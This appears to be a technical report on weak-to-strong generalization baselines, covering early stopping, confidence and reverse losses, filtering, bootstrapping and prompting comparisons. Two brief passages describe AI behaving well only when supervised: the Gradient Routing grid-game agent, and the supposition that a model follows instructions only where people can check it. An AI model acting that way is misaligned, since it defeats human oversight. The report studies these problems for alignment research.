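The misfit theorem does not guarantee any improvement for a student that can fit the weak labels perfectly, since its misfit would be zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even such a student can beat its supervisor if training stops early enough.

One study uses two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights. The supervisor is narrow and learns from correct labels as well as its size permits, so all its errors come from limited capacity. The student is much wider, and its output weights start at zero and are trained on the supervisor's predictions.

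The supervisor's function is a sum of components. After training for time t, an infinitely wide student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component, where ψ is the speed at which the student learns it. Suppose the correct pattern has ψ = 1 and one of the supervisor's errors has ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the pattern and about 5% of the error. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the error as well.

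Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. During training, one part of the error falls as the student learns the target, and another rises as the student picks up the supervisor's random mistakes. Without early stopping, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor. This happens even though they assume unlimited data, so memorising individual examples plays no role.

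Medvedev and colleagues had already proved that the possible gain also has a limit: when the target has unit size, the student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's can be no lower than 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time achieves improvement of this order when the target consists of patterns of a single complexity. If the target mixes simple and complex patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. Their results for these networks rely on approximations that they have not fully proved but that closely match their simulations.

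The theory shows that a baseline with no stopping rule can score a PGR of zero even when an earlier checkpoint from the same training run is a much better student. Practitioners cannot use the theory to decide when to stop, because the best time depends on the unknown target. The theory also does not imply that language models need early stopping to beat their supervisors, since naively trained students usually do so without it.

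*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds a somewhat different pattern in a model of harder tasks. The student improves at first and then levels off. The analysis guarantees progress only while the student's distance from the correct solution exceeds φ/μ, where φ is the largest distortion caused by the weak labels and μ is the strength of the pull towards the solution. The guarantee also requires pretraining to have placed the student fairly close to the solution. A randomly initialised student in this model fails to learn even from ground truth.

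Yao and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters by using hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, but with more pretraining, students began to succeed fairly abruptly. Yao and colleagues accept that pretraining is not necessary in every setting, as Medvedev and colleagues' result shows. For experiments with language models, however, the starting checkpoint is another choice that the term "naive fine-tuning" leaves open.

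### Early stopping against Gradient Routing

An experiment from a neighbouring field shows how much a missing stopping rule can affect a comparison. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested a training method of the same name in a simple game meant to represent training with limited supervision. The method controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that particular abilities develop in particular parts.

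An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing a Diamond and a Ghost, and reaching either one ends the episode. In supervised episodes, the agent receives +1 for the Diamond and −1 for the Ghost. In unsupervised episodes, it receives +1 for either. If it reaches neither within the time limit, it receives 0. The agent can see whether an episode is supervised, so it can learn to behave well only when supervised.

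In the original experiment, the naively trained agent avoided the Ghost when supervised but went to a nearby Ghost when unsupervised. Gradient Routing achieved some success with 1% of episodes supervised, and with 5% it matched other methods that had six times as much supervision. The paper concluded that Gradient Routing was "strictly better than feasible baselines at low oversight".

Researchers who reran the experiment in 2026 noticed that the naive agent's performance rose to a peak and then declined. The original comparison had trained it for a fixed number of steps and so missed the peak. They added early stopping while leaving the rest of the naive training unchanged:

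1. Supervise 1% of episodes and divide these into a training part and a held-out part. In one version, each part contained 0.5% of all episodes.
2. Train the agent without ever updating it on the held-out episodes.
3. Score the agent on the held-out episodes at regular intervals.
4. Keep the version with the highest score.

The researchers ran each method with eight seeds. At 1% supervision, the naive agent with early stopping performed only a little worse than Gradient Routing. They had picked the stopping settings by hand, which may have favoured this baseline, although they did not search for the best values. They also tested a range of supervision levels with randomly chosen stopping settings, without selecting the best runs. The baseline again came close to Gradient Routing overall, though its results were unstable when supervision was very scarce.

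That wider comparison is less precise than the one at 1% because the researchers read the competing methods' average scores off a graph in the original paper and left out the confidence intervals. Small differences between the curves are therefore not informative.

The experiment also differs from weak-to-strong training in that both methods use some true rewards. The early-stopping rule chooses a version of the agent by its score on them, which would be invalid ground-truth stopping in a weak-to-strong experiment. It is legitimate here because the problem allows a small number of reliable labels, and Gradient Routing uses them too. The researchers consider the setting closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which only some episodes have a trustworthy reward. Their result therefore does not show that early stopping on weak labels would rival a complex weak-to-strong method.

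Holding out episodes leaves fewer true rewards for training, and the choice of agent can depend heavily on which few episodes are held out. Those episodes also need to resemble the ones the agent will eventually be tested on, which may be hard to arrange outside a small game.

Gradient Routing's one remaining advantage was that, at some levels of supervision, its best performance was significantly higher than anything the naive agent reached during training. Early stopping can only choose among the versions that a training run produces, so a better stopping rule could not have closed that part of the gap.

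## The confidence loss and other small changes to training

Burns and colleagues' confidence loss is the best-known alternative to naive fine-tuning, and it changes only the training target. It needs no extra model or data, so it is a natural second baseline, but its results vary widely between models and datasets.

### How the confidence loss works

Naive fine-tuning moves the student's probability p towards the weak label y. The confidence loss is still cross-entropy, but against a mixed target:

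target = (1 − α) × y + α × h

Here h is the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α controls how much the student's own answer counts.

Suppose the weak label is 0.4, the student's prediction is 0.8, and the threshold and α are both 0.5. The hardened prediction is 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Naive fine-tuning would move the student towards 0.4, which is a "no", while the confidence loss moves it only towards 0.7, which is still a "yes". The size of the gradient on the student's log-odds equals the distance between prediction and target, so it falls from 0.4 to 0.1. With α at 0.75, the target would be 0.85, and training would make the student more confident in "yes" even though the weak label is "no".

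Once α reaches 0.5, the target can never be on the opposite side of 0.5 from the hardened prediction. The weak label for an example then cannot directly reverse the student's answer to it, although training on other examples still can. The student first has to learn from the supervisor what the task is, so Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

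### The threshold and class balance

The threshold t is the median prediction in each batch, so half of the hardened predictions are "yes". Without this rule, a student that started out answering "yes" to almost everything could be rewarded for continuing to do so.

The rule assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was approximately true of the balanced language tasks. If only 6 of the 32 correct answers in a batch were "yes", the median threshold would still turn 16 predictions into "yes", and at least 10 of those would be wrong. For unbalanced tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels, but if the supervisor labels too many or too few answers "yes", the estimate will be wrong in the same direction. They consider the mechanism practical only for classification with few classes.

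Unlike naive fine-tuning, the confidence loss assumes that classes are balanced, which is correct on a balanced benchmark. Researchers can check how much this matters by moving the naive student's decision threshold to its median prediction before scoring it. Any improvement from moving the threshold comes from knowing the class balance, not from reinforcing the student's own predictions.

### A large gain for the widest gap

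The confidence loss raised median PGR on Burns and colleagues' language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

The researchers kept GPT-4 out of their tuning, so tuning on the test is unlikely to explain the result for the largest student. But the largest students also had the higher maximum α, so model size may not explain the whole difference between large and small students.

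The loss appears to work as intended. Students trained with it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the most successful cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. But the loss's benefit largely disappeared when the prompt revealed the weak model's answer. Average PGR fell to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, from about 0.8 on the original tasks.

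### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on public models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The students trained for three epochs with LoRA. The comparison covers the 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" item higher than a randomly chosen "no" item. AUC depends only on how the model ranks items, so it would not reflect any benefit that came purely from a better-placed decision threshold.

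The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If neither loss were better, chance would produce 16 or more wins only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI used tests that also account for the size of the differences, and these gave weaker evidence. A paired t-test gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = .079. This suggests that the confidence loss tended to do worse by larger margins than it did better. Both tests were one-sided, testing only for an improvement, and two-sided versions would roughly double the p-values.

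EleutherAI's finding that the confidence loss had little effect is consistent with the original result. EleutherAI estimated where its pair of models would fall on Burns and colleagues' graph, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, the pair falls in a region where the original study also found little effect.

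EleutherAI also tried several other changes, none of which improved results consistently:

- **Entropy loss.** This uses the student's soft prediction in place of the hardened one, which amounts to penalising uncertainty.
- **Confidence window.** The student trains only on examples that it is unsure about, so weak labels cannot change answers it is already confident in.
- **Probes.** A simple classifier learns to predict the weak labels from the strong model's internal activations. The team tried logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method. Both did badly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student.
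- **Filtering.** The student trains without the 10% of examples on which a probe disagrees most with the weak labels. A more elaborate filter called TopoFilter removed more than that on seven datasets.
- **Relabelling.** The student trains on a probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's.
- **Strong-to-strong training.** The trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the new labels. The team did this twice.

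Unless stated otherwise, EleutherAI trained its students with the confidence loss at α = 0.5. The experiments with probes, filtering and retraining therefore show that these changes did not reliably improve on the confidence loss. They do not directly compare the changes with naive fine-tuning, but the conclusion would probably be the same because the two losses performed so similarly here.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also warns that its negative results may not apply to larger models, where the confidence loss seems to work much better.

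### Reverse losses

Another small change is to swap the roles of the weak label and the student's prediction in the loss. Reverse cross-entropy is

−p log y − (1 − p) log(1 − y)

Reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the entropy of the student's prediction from the reverse cross-entropy. Like ordinary cross-entropy, it is lowest when the student's prediction equals the weak label, but its gradients are different. For a student at 0.8 and a weak label of 0.4, the gradient with respect to the student's log-odds is 0.40 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.29 with reverse KL. For a student at 0.99 and the same label, it rises to 0.59 with ordinary cross-entropy but falls to 0.05 with reverse KL. The weak label can therefore have little effect on a very confident student, as with the confidence loss, but reverse KL doesn't need a threshold or an assumption about class balance.

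However, reverse KL is more sensitive than ordinary cross-entropy to labels that are confidently wrong. If the weak label were 0.001, reverse KL would pull a student predicting 0.8 towards it with a strength of 1.33, compared with 0.80 for cross-entropy.

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared forward and reverse losses on two sets of human-assistant dialogues, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. They used GPT-2 models of four sizes and ran each experiment with three seeds. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Smaller Pythia models showed similar trends. On the harmlessness data, adding a confidence term helped modestly, and the reverse version of the combined loss again did better than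 the ordinary one.

The 12 settings reuse the same few models and two datasets, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Forward KL and ordinary cross-entropy differ only by a constant when the labels are fixed, so any difference between students trained with them can only be noise or a numerical detail. The gains from the reverse losses can be compared with that difference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, that both datasets were binary, and that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise. Their main argument for reverse KL is that a weak supervisor's probabilities for unlikely classes are unreliable, which is a weaker argument when there are only two classes.

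*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) defines a loss that mixes reverse and ordinary cross-entropy. The proportions depend on the supervisor's confidence, which on yes/no tasks is measured as the distance of the weak label from 0.5.

### Six losses on the same tasks

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares several of these losses by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The table shows the naive student's accuracy and, for each of the other losses, the difference from that accuracy in percentage points. It leaves out the paper's own method, which also uses correct labels from another dataset.

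| Loss | GPT-2 supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning (accuracy, %) | 77.90 | 65.89 | 71.99 | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Confidence loss | +4.30 | −3.67 | +1.38 | +1.40 | +1.68 | −0.03 |
| Product loss | +3.70 | −4.87 | +1.41 | +1.30 | +1.62 | +1.58 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | −3.90 | −3.06 | −4.22 | +1.50 | +0.94 | −1.24 |
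| Reverse KL | +0.60 | +0.40 | +2.11 | +0.50 | +1.77 | +1.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +2.10 | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.70 | +2.48 | +0.47 |

The product loss, another idea from Burns and colleagues, multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the target would be 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two predictions symmetrically.

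The confidence loss produced both the largest gain in the table and one of the larger drops. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it left the student below the floor, with a PGR of −10.76% against 3.92% for naive fine-tuning. The other two loss functions that rely on the student's own predictions also lost at least 3 points there, while reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon stayed within half a point of the naive student. Perhaps the student had learned so little about the task that reinforcing its answers mostly reinforced mistakes.

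Reverse KL is the only alternative that beat naive fine-tuning in all six cases, though often by a small margin. The paper's tables have no error bars, so differences of half a point are weak evidence. In the RAVEN results, the confidence loss also did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning on reviews by unfamiliar reviewers.

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues also tried a noise-resistant version of cross-entropy, adding random noise to the weak labels, averaging the student's weights over training, and rewarding consistent answers to rephrased questions. None of these helped, which is a reason not to require them as baselines. But Burns and colleagues did not tune them thoroughly, so the results do not show that these methods cannot work.

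### Training only on confident labels

If the supervisor's confidence is informative, dropping the labels it is unsure about should leave more accurate labels for training. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern in language tasks and chess, even though the supervisors' confidence was typically a good guide to accuracy.

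Filtering discards at least four-fifths of the data, and the examples that remain tend to be easy. Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of easy examples in a separate experiment that used only correct labels and a fixed number of training examples. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples into the training set. Filtering therefore helps only if the benefit of cleaner labels outweighs the harm of a narrower range of examples, which is more likely when the original labels are very noisy.

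Confident examples can be unrepresentative in other ways. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) includes experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, such as water behind a waterbird. In one setting, mismatched photographs were rare in the supervisor's training data but made up half of the student's. The examples the trained student was most confident about were almost all matched, and both models already labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting by confidence would leave out most of the examples the student needed to improve on.

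### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step in model size with several smaller ones. The weak supervisor labels data to train a slightly larger model, which then labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student.

In chess, where naive fine-tuning works poorly across wide gaps, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off, and the largest students benefited most. But in preliminary experiments they found only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. This fits the results of naive fine-tuning. A wider gap did not reduce PGR on those tasks, so there was less reason to divide it into steps.

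The chess comparison gave the chain more data than naive fine-tuning. Each step of the chain used a new set of 50,000 weakly labelled puzzles, for a total of 150,000, while naive fine-tuning used 50,000. The final student trained on 50,000 puzzles either way, but a control that trained the naive student on all 150,000 would show whether extra data could produce a similar gain.

In the bootstrapping baseline in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, an intermediate language model with about 3 billion parameters trains on the weak labels and then relabels the same examples for the final student. This needs no extra data, but the intermediate model may reproduce errors it has just learned. Papers that include bootstrapping need to specify which version they ran.

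### When researchers cannot change the loss

Companies that offer fine-tuning through an online interface often let customers supply training examples but not a loss function. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had this restriction when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. In place of the confidence loss, they included two answers to every training question, one from the weak model and one from the strong model itself.

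The task was to learn to talk like a pirate from weak models whose answers had the right style but often contained factual errors. GPT-4o graded the trained student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and style. On a shortened version of the TruthfulQA benchmark, the substitute averaged 6.9 for content and 3.8 for style across four weak supervisors. Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on style (7.3) but worse on content (3.8). The paper's own method, which has the strong model rewrite the weak answers before training, scored 7.3 on both.

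For a yes/no question, training on both answers would resemble the confidence loss at α = 0.5, since averaging the two cross-entropy losses gives the same mixed target. But the strong model's answers were generated before fine-tuning and stayed fixed, whereas the confidence loss uses the student's current predictions. Half of the training data therefore trained the student to keep its original, non-pirate style, and would not have reinforced any progress it made in picking up the pirate style. The substitute also had no warm-up period in which the weak labels dominated, and no threshold, which has no obvious equivalent for free text.

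The low style scores are therefore not good evidence about the confidence loss. The substitute is a different but reasonable baseline that mixes the original model's answers into the weak data, and it should have its own name in a results table. Researchers could get closer to the confidence loss by training in several short rounds and collecting new answers from the partly trained student before each one. They would still need to check the approximation on an open model where they could run both versions.

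### What to include in a standard comparison

Every weak-to-strong comparison should include naive fine-tuning. Comparisons on classification tasks should also include the confidence loss, which takes little compute and has produced the largest reported gain of any simple change to the loss. Reverse KL is a good third baseline because it needs no threshold or mixing weight and its gains have been fairly consistent, though the evidence comes from few datasets and mostly small models.

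Confidence filtering is worth adding when the weak labels are barely better than guessing. Bootstrapping is most relevant when naive fine-tuning works poorly across a wide gap between the models, as in chess. It is also an important control for any new method that uses intermediate models.

The confidence loss should be tuned with reasonable care. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* tried four values of α, from 0.2 to 0.8, for its confidence-loss baseline. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) includes both the original and adaptive versions of the loss in its image experiments, and sets aside 20% of the student's data for tuning.

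Even a well-tuned confidence loss cannot replace naive fine-tuning as a baseline, because it sometimes performs worse. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, a new method that scored 64% would beat the confidence loss by almost 2 points but trail naive fine-tuning by almost 2. A paper that reported only the confidence loss would present this method as an improvement, even though it did worse than naive fine-tuning. Readers also could not separate the effect of the weak labels alone from the effects of α, the warm-up and the assumed class balance.

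## Prompting as a test of whether weak labels are needed

Naive fine-tuning, the confidence loss and their variants all train the student on weak labels. Comparing them shows which way of using the labels works best, but not whether the student needed the labels. A capable pretrained model can often do a task once someone describes it, and prompting measures how well it does without fine-tuning.

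### Three prompting procedures

Zero-shot prompting gives the strong model a description of the task and a test question, with no examples. Few-shot prompting adds a few answered examples before the question, using either weak labels or ground truth as the answers. Neither method changes the model's weights.

| Procedure | Labels in the prompt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | Can the strong model do the task unaided? |
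| Few-shot with weak labels | A few weak labels | Is training needed to make use of weak labels? |
| Few-shot with ground truth | A few correct labels | How well can a prompt work with perfect examples? |

Zero-shot prompting and weak-label prompting are baselines, because a valid method could use either. Few-shot prompting with ground truth uses labels that a valid method can't, so it is a second ceiling alongside the fine-tuned one. The difference between few-shot results with correct labels and with weak labels shows how much label errors in the prompt reduce accuracy.

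Suppose again that a new training method scores 74%. If zero-shot prompting scores 75%, the method is no improvement. If zero-shot prompting scores 60% and weak-label prompting scores 74%, the weakly labelled examples helped, but training on them added nothing. If weak-label prompting scores only 66%, the method scores 8 points higher, though it probably also used thousands more labels.

That difference in the number of labels makes weak-label prompting a rough test of whether training is needed. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, five of its labels have a 17% chance of all being correct and a 16% chance of being mostly wrong. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples can average out some errors, but a prompt with five examples can do little of this. The prompting score should therefore be averaged over several random draws of examples. The model can also learn the answer format from the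 examples, so an improvement over zero-shot prompting does not prove that the labels were informative. Comparing the results with those from prompts with random labels can separate the two effects.

In some training methods, the strong model relabels the data using a few-shot prompt of weakly labelled examples, then trains on the new labels. Prompting alone is then both an ablation and a baseline, and it shows whether the training step was worth adding.

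### Results on seven language tasks

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on seven of their 22 language tasks: science questions (SciQ), two reading-comprehension sets (CosmosQA and QuAIL), questions about social situations (Social IQa), and three sets of ethical judgements. They wrote a short prompt for each task. In the SciQ prompt, they explained that a science question and an answer would follow, and told the model to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

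The first experiments used ground-truth labels for both fine-tuning and five-shot prompting. Zero-shot and five-shot accuracy were poor for most model sizes but rose steeply for larger models. With the largest models, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

When weak labels replaced the correct ones in the five-shot prompts, accuracy fell, though it fell less when the supervisor was stronger. Weak-label prompting did worse than naive fine-tuning on weak labels for small students, but matched or beat it for the largest. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than weak-label prompting.

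The results are curves averaged over the seven tasks, with no table of values, so they support a ranking but not a precise estimate of the differences. The average also gives a lot of weight to ethics, since three of the seven tasks come from the same ethics benchmark.

Some details of the experiment probably worked against prompting. The models were base models, which have only been pretrained and do not readily follow instructions. A chat model, which is trained further to follow instructions, might have done much better with the same prompts. The confidence loss also benefited from assuming that half the answers were "yes". If the prompted models had no matching correction, that assumption may account for some of the confidence loss's lead. The prompts also contained only five examples, and longer prompts might have narrowed the lead further.

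Prompting improved so quickly with model size that the 2023 results may understate its strength as a baseline for more capable models. A study that uses a large student and reports only fine-tuning baselines omits the alternative most likely to match its method. For example, the comparison of losses in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cannot show how many SciQ and CosmosQA questions its student could have answered from a prompt alone.

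### Zero-shot chess

Prompting a model to solve chess puzzles requires no written instructions. The pretraining data for Burns and colleagues' models included games recorded as lists of moves, all between players with an Elo rating of at least 1800. The researchers presented each puzzle in the same format, so the model only had to continue the list. The recorded moves were not always the best ones, but this prompting still gave the strong zero-shot baseline that some students with very weak supervisors failed to match.

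A related experiment shows why the comparison should also account for puzzle difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned models on correct moves, but only for easy puzzles, with maximum ratings between 800 and 1300. These models beat the zero-shot baseline on the full test set because they did better on easy and moderately difficult puzzles. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about the same as the baseline or slightly worse.

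The same could happen with weak labels, which tend to be least reliable on hard questions. A student could beat the prompted model on average by doing better on questions the supervisor already gets right. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, using ground truth only for the analysis.

### Why losing to a prompt matters

The case for requiring a zero-shot baseline can be set out in four steps:

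1. A zero-shot prompt uses no weak labels.
2. Its score is therefore a level of accuracy that the strong model can reach without weak supervision.
3. Weak supervision improves accuracy only if the model does better with it than it could have done without it.
4. If the student scores no higher than the prompted model, the experiment has not shown such an improvement.

The second step fails if the prompt contains information from labels. Someone who tries 50 wordings and keeps the one with the highest ground-truth accuracy has used forbidden labels to choose the prompt. The step also assumes that people can describe the task, which is often reasonable even when they cannot check the answers. For example, a manager can ask for secure code without being able to recognise it.

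The third step compares the strong model with itself, as a zero-shot baseline does. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar comparison, measuring how much the strong student improves with weak-to-strong training rather than whether it overtakes its supervisor. The gain can be negative. Burns and colleagues note earlier findings that fine-tuned models sometimes perform worse than zero-shot prompted ones on data unlike their training data. A zero-shot baseline is therefore especially useful in experiments with distribution shift.

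This means only that the experiment has not shown a benefit from the weak labels. They might still contain useful information that the method failed to extract. Or the student and the prompted model might be equally accurate but make different mistakes, in which case combining them could beat both. A direct test is to keep the task description in the student's input during fine-tuning. If the resulting student beats the prompted model, training on the weak labels has added something beyond the description.

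If a student beats a prompt, that does not necessarily mean it learned much from the weak labels about which answers were correct. It may have won because the prompt was poorly worded, or because it learned the right answer format during fine-tuning.

### Two invented tasks

How much a prompt can replace weak labels depends on how much of the task people can put into words. For example, a prompt can state the whole rule for deciding whether a chemical equation is balanced: each element must have the same number of atoms on both sides. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70% on this task, the naive student 85% and the ceiling model 95%, for a PGR of 0.6. If the prompted model scores 92%, one sentence of instructions worked better than training on the weak labels, where the student had to work out the rule from examples of which 30% were wrong.

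Now suppose the model must predict which of two summaries a magazine's editors would choose. The editors have consistent tastes but have never written them down. The weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, so PGR is 0.5. A prompt asking which summary a good editor would prefer scores 58%. PGR is lower than in the chemistry task, but the evidence that weak supervision helped is much stronger, because the student beats the prompt by 22 points.

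Someone might then read the weak labels, notice that the editors favour summaries that open with a number, and add this to the prompt. If the new prompt scores 79%, training has contributed almost nothing. The labels were still needed, because the added sentence came from them. Although the new prompt contains no examples, it belongs with weak-label prompting when researchers compare the information each procedure used.

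Most real tasks fall between these two. Science questions are close to the chemistry task, since "is this answer correct?" describes them almost completely. Reward modelling is closer to the magazine task, because people can say in general terms what makes a reply helpful, but not how raters will weigh brevity against detail in every case. Strong results for prompting on science questions are therefore weak evidence that it would work as well for reward modelling.

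### The objection from pretraining

Burns and colleagues doubt that their prompting results will hold for future models, because the pretraining text may have included tasks similar to the ones they tested. They think it highly likely that it included simple science questions like those in SciQ. This leakage could inflate results for every procedure, but they conjecture that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A prompt sets up a text for the model to continue, so it may work best when pretraining included many similar texts. They think few-shot prompting encourages a model to predict some useful kind of human writing, while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it has learned, however it learned it. Partly for this reason, they concentrate on fine-tuning.

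They did not test the conjecture, and leakage alone is not enough to support it, because fine-tuning depends on pretraining too, as Yao and colleagues showed in their checkpoint experiments. Supporting the conjecture would require evidence that prompting depends on familiar material more than fine-tuning does.

One test would compare prompting with fine-tuning on weak labels, using familiar and unfamiliar tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose prompting scores 80% on familiar tasks and 60% on unfamiliar ones, while fine-tuning scores 78% and 70%. Prompting's larger drop, 20 points against 8, would support the conjecture. If both dropped by about the same amount, prompting would be no more misleading than fine-tuning. Questions written after the model's training data was collected would rule out memorised answers, though not familiarity with that kind of question. Tasks based on newly invented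 rules would be a stricter test. Researchers could also prompt a series of pretraining checkpoints, fine-tune each on the same weak labels, and see which score rises faster as pretraining continues.

The conjecture, if correct, limits what a result on a current benchmark implies about future models, but it doesn't excuse a method for doing worse than prompting on that benchmark. If a strong model can already answer SciQ questions when asked, SciQ is a poor benchmark for demonstrating the value of weak labels, whether or not the ability came from leaked material. It is better to find tasks on which prompting fails, and to keep reporting the prompting score so that readers can confirm the failure.

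### A task with no possible prompt

Burns and colleagues' image experiment partly achieves this. DINO, the strong model, had never seen classification labels and cannot take written instructions, so it could not be prompted. It still outperformed its supervisor, AlexNet, after training on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images.

DINO's representations may separate dogs from cats, but its training never connects either group with a category name, so the experiment needed some form of supervision. The experiment therefore shows that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model was never trained to express, which supports the view that weak-to-strong generalisation is more than the recall of leaked answers.

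It cannot settle whether leakage favours prompting over fine-tuning, because there is no prompting score to compare. Labels were necessary in this case, but this does not show that language models need them. Much of what the weak labels supplied was the link between visual features and category names, and a language model can usually get the equivalent from a task description. Vision models that also learn from text, such as CLIP, can classify images from written category names, so papers that use them should include a zero-shot baseline.

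### The case for simply giving instructions

Prompting may also remain a strong baseline for models far beyond human ability. People supervising such a model might not understand either of two actions it proposes, so their labels comparing the two would be close to random. They would still know broadly what they wanted, and could tell the model to do the job well without harming anyone. If the model reliably follows instructions, this would probably work better than training on labels known to be unreliable.

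The argument assumes that a model trained to follow instructions on many tasks that people can check will also follow instructions on tasks they cannot check. This seems plausible, since "do what the instruction says" is a simpler rule than "do what the instruction says unless the task is too hard for people to check". The assumption could fail if the model has learned to behave well only where people can catch mistakes, though training on weak labels might be no safer in that case.

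A chat model's zero-shot score also depends on supervision, because the model learned to follow instructions through earlier training, much of it based on human judgement. Prompting a chat model therefore shows that weak labels *for this task* may be unnecessary, but not whether the earlier training would still work if people could reliably judge only a small part of what the model does.

To compare prompting with training on weak labels, researchers could train one copy of a base model to follow instructions, using correct labels on easy tasks only, and then prompt it on a hard task it had not trained on. They would fine-tune a second copy on weak labels for the hard task. Giving a third copy both kinds of training would show whether weak labels still help a model that already follows instructions. This experiment would be more informative than comparing a fine-tuned base model with a commercial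 chat model, because the chat model may have trained on thousands of related tasks.

### What to disclose about a prompting baseline

The label "zero-shot" alone leaves out even more about how a score was produced than "naive fine-tuning" does. Burns and colleagues give the model family, the wording of each prompt and the number of examples, but not how many wordings they tried or whether they calibrated the answers. This report recommends including those two details as well, because each of these choices can change the result of the comparison.

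Papers should state whether the prompted model is a base or chat model, and whether it is the same version that the method trains. If the student starts from a base model, the prompted base model's score isolates the effect of weak-label training, while a chat model's score shows what is possible with additional training. Reporting both scores avoids a choice between an unfairly weak baseline and an unfairly strong one.

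Researchers should print the full prompt and say how many versions they tried and how they chose among them. Suppose a researcher scores ten equally good prompts on 1,000 questions each. At 75% accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would overstate that prompt's true accuracy by about 2 points on average. The overstatement is smaller in practice because the prompts share the same questions, but it still favours the baseline. Researchers can instead fix one prompt in advance or report the average over several. They can also choose the prompt that agrees best with the weak labels, but then the baseline is no longer label-free. Wen and colleagues' carefully optimised prompt is harder to beat than a single plain wording, so it is even more important to know how they optimised it.

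Calibration means correcting a model's general tendency to favour one answer. Suppose a model is asked whether an answer is correct, and it gives "yes" a probability of about 0.8 when the answer is correct and 0.6 when it is wrong. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it classifies every answer as correct and scores 50% on a balanced test. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes nearly all its classifications right without any change to the model. Researchers should report where they set the threshold, what information they used to set it, and whether they applied the same correction to the trained students. They should also report whether they took answers from the model's probabilities or from generated text, and how they scored replies that gave no clear answer.

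For few-shot prompts, readers also need to know how many examples the researchers used, how they chose and ordered them, where the labels came from, and how much accuracy varied between draws of examples.

Finally, papers should say whether the prompted model could reason before answering. A student with a two-output classification layer, like those in Burns and colleagues' language experiments, has to answer in one step. A prompted model can write out intermediate steps first, which often helps with mathematics and other multi-step problems. If it beats the student this way, weak labels may still be unnecessary for reaching that accuracy, but the prompted model has used more computation per question. Reporting its accuracy with and without reasoning shows how much of its lead depends on the extra computation. If the student can also write out its reasoning, both models should have the same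 limit on reasoning length.

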